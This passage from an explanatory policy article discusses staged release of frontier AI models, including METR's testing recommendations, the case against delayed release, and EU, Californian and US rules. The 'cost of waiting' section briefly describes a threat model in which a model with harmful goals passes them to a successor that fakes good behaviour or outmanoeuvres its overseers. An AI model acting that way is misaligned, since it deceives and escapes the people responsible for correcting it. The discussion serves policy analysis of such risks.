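Withdrawing a model also leaves some risk in place. METR points out that taking a model offline ends misuse by outside customers, and stopping internal use ends the risks from that use, but someone could still steal the weights. In this respect, training a model is harder to reverse than offering it to the public as a hosted service.

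METR still thinks testing before release is probably necessary, since it can prevent many harms by outside users. It also wants developers to test earlier, at the latest before many employees start using a model, and to improve their security, internal monitoring and openness about unreleased models. These recommendations are compatible with staged access if the developer treats its own staff and AI agents as the first stage. Anthropic started using the first version of Mythos internally on February 24, six weeks before it announced Glasswing. A test completed just before the announcement would have come too late for anything that went wrong in those six weeks.

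### The cost of waiting

Others worry that staged access keeps powerful models in too few hands. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, written while Fable 5 was offline, argues against delaying a public release unless the company also slows its development and internal use of AI.

Companies use their existing models to build the next ones. The argument is that a model with harmful goals, or one that serves only a few people, may pass those goals on to a more capable successor. By the time anyone tests the successor for public release, it may be able to fake good behaviour or outmanoeuvre the people trying to stop it. Delaying the release doesn't prevent harmful goals from being passed on inside the company. During the delay, the gap between what insiders and the public can use also keeps growing. Fewer people see how fast AI is advancing, outside safety researchers have to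 study weaker models, and a small group gains an advantage over everyone else.

The most obvious objection to early release is that it also helps criminals. AI Futures Notes accepts that once models can help cause a catastrophe, a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. It also accepts that public access helps rival companies speed up their own AI research, which may be the biggest drawback of releasing early. It nevertheless argues that Mythos was not dangerous enough to justify waiting, and tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released it soon after training.

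Glasswing is evidence that delaying public release can help cybersecurity. The partners found thousands of serious flaws before the public had a model of similar ability, although each discovery helps only if somebody fixes the flaw. Anthropic expected other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so defenders could gain only limited time.

The split between Fable and Mythos also answers part of the objection. The public gets nearly the full model for most work, with restrictions mainly in biology and cybersecurity. But in those fields, somebody has to decide who gets access. The organisations that joined Glasswing in June came from more than 15 countries. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic was negotiating with the US government over who would get access next. AI Futures Notes raises concerns about this kind of concentration.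 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company has since expanded its verification programmes, which should help if approval depends on clear criteria and not on a company's or government's preferences.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must notify the EU, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents. Developers can choose to show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, whose signatories agree to keep monitoring their models after release.

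California's SB 53 applies its fullest requirements to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to AI Futures Notes, before these developers release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, they must publish a report on their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. After release, they must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from the start of 2027.

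None of these rules sets a score that every model must meet. Developers still choose most of their own thresholds, so the legal duty to respect a threshold can be no stricter than the developer's wording.

In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026 that set up a voluntary system for giving the government early access to models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) tells agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they offer it to other trusted partners. The government can therefore test a model before it enters a programme like Glasswing, as well as before public release. Because the test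 is classified, the public may never learn the threshold.

The order states that its section on releasing models doesn't authorise compulsory licensing, but ten days later the government used a separate power to require export licences for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The details of the voluntary system were still secret in October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system in its headline, and asks which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, AISI could lose early access to American models.

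When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic made four commitments to the US government:

- It will give government testers early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, and provide staff to help them.
- It will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
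- It will work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

The second commitment is the most useful for checking a threshold after release, because the government can test a repair instead of relying on the company's description. But Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant, and it sets no deadline for reporting them.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would make much of this compulsory. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators into their offices, and the government could stop a training run it considered too dangerous. A company with a much stronger model might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Unlike most existing rules, the waiting period would apply before public release, while the company is still the model's only user.
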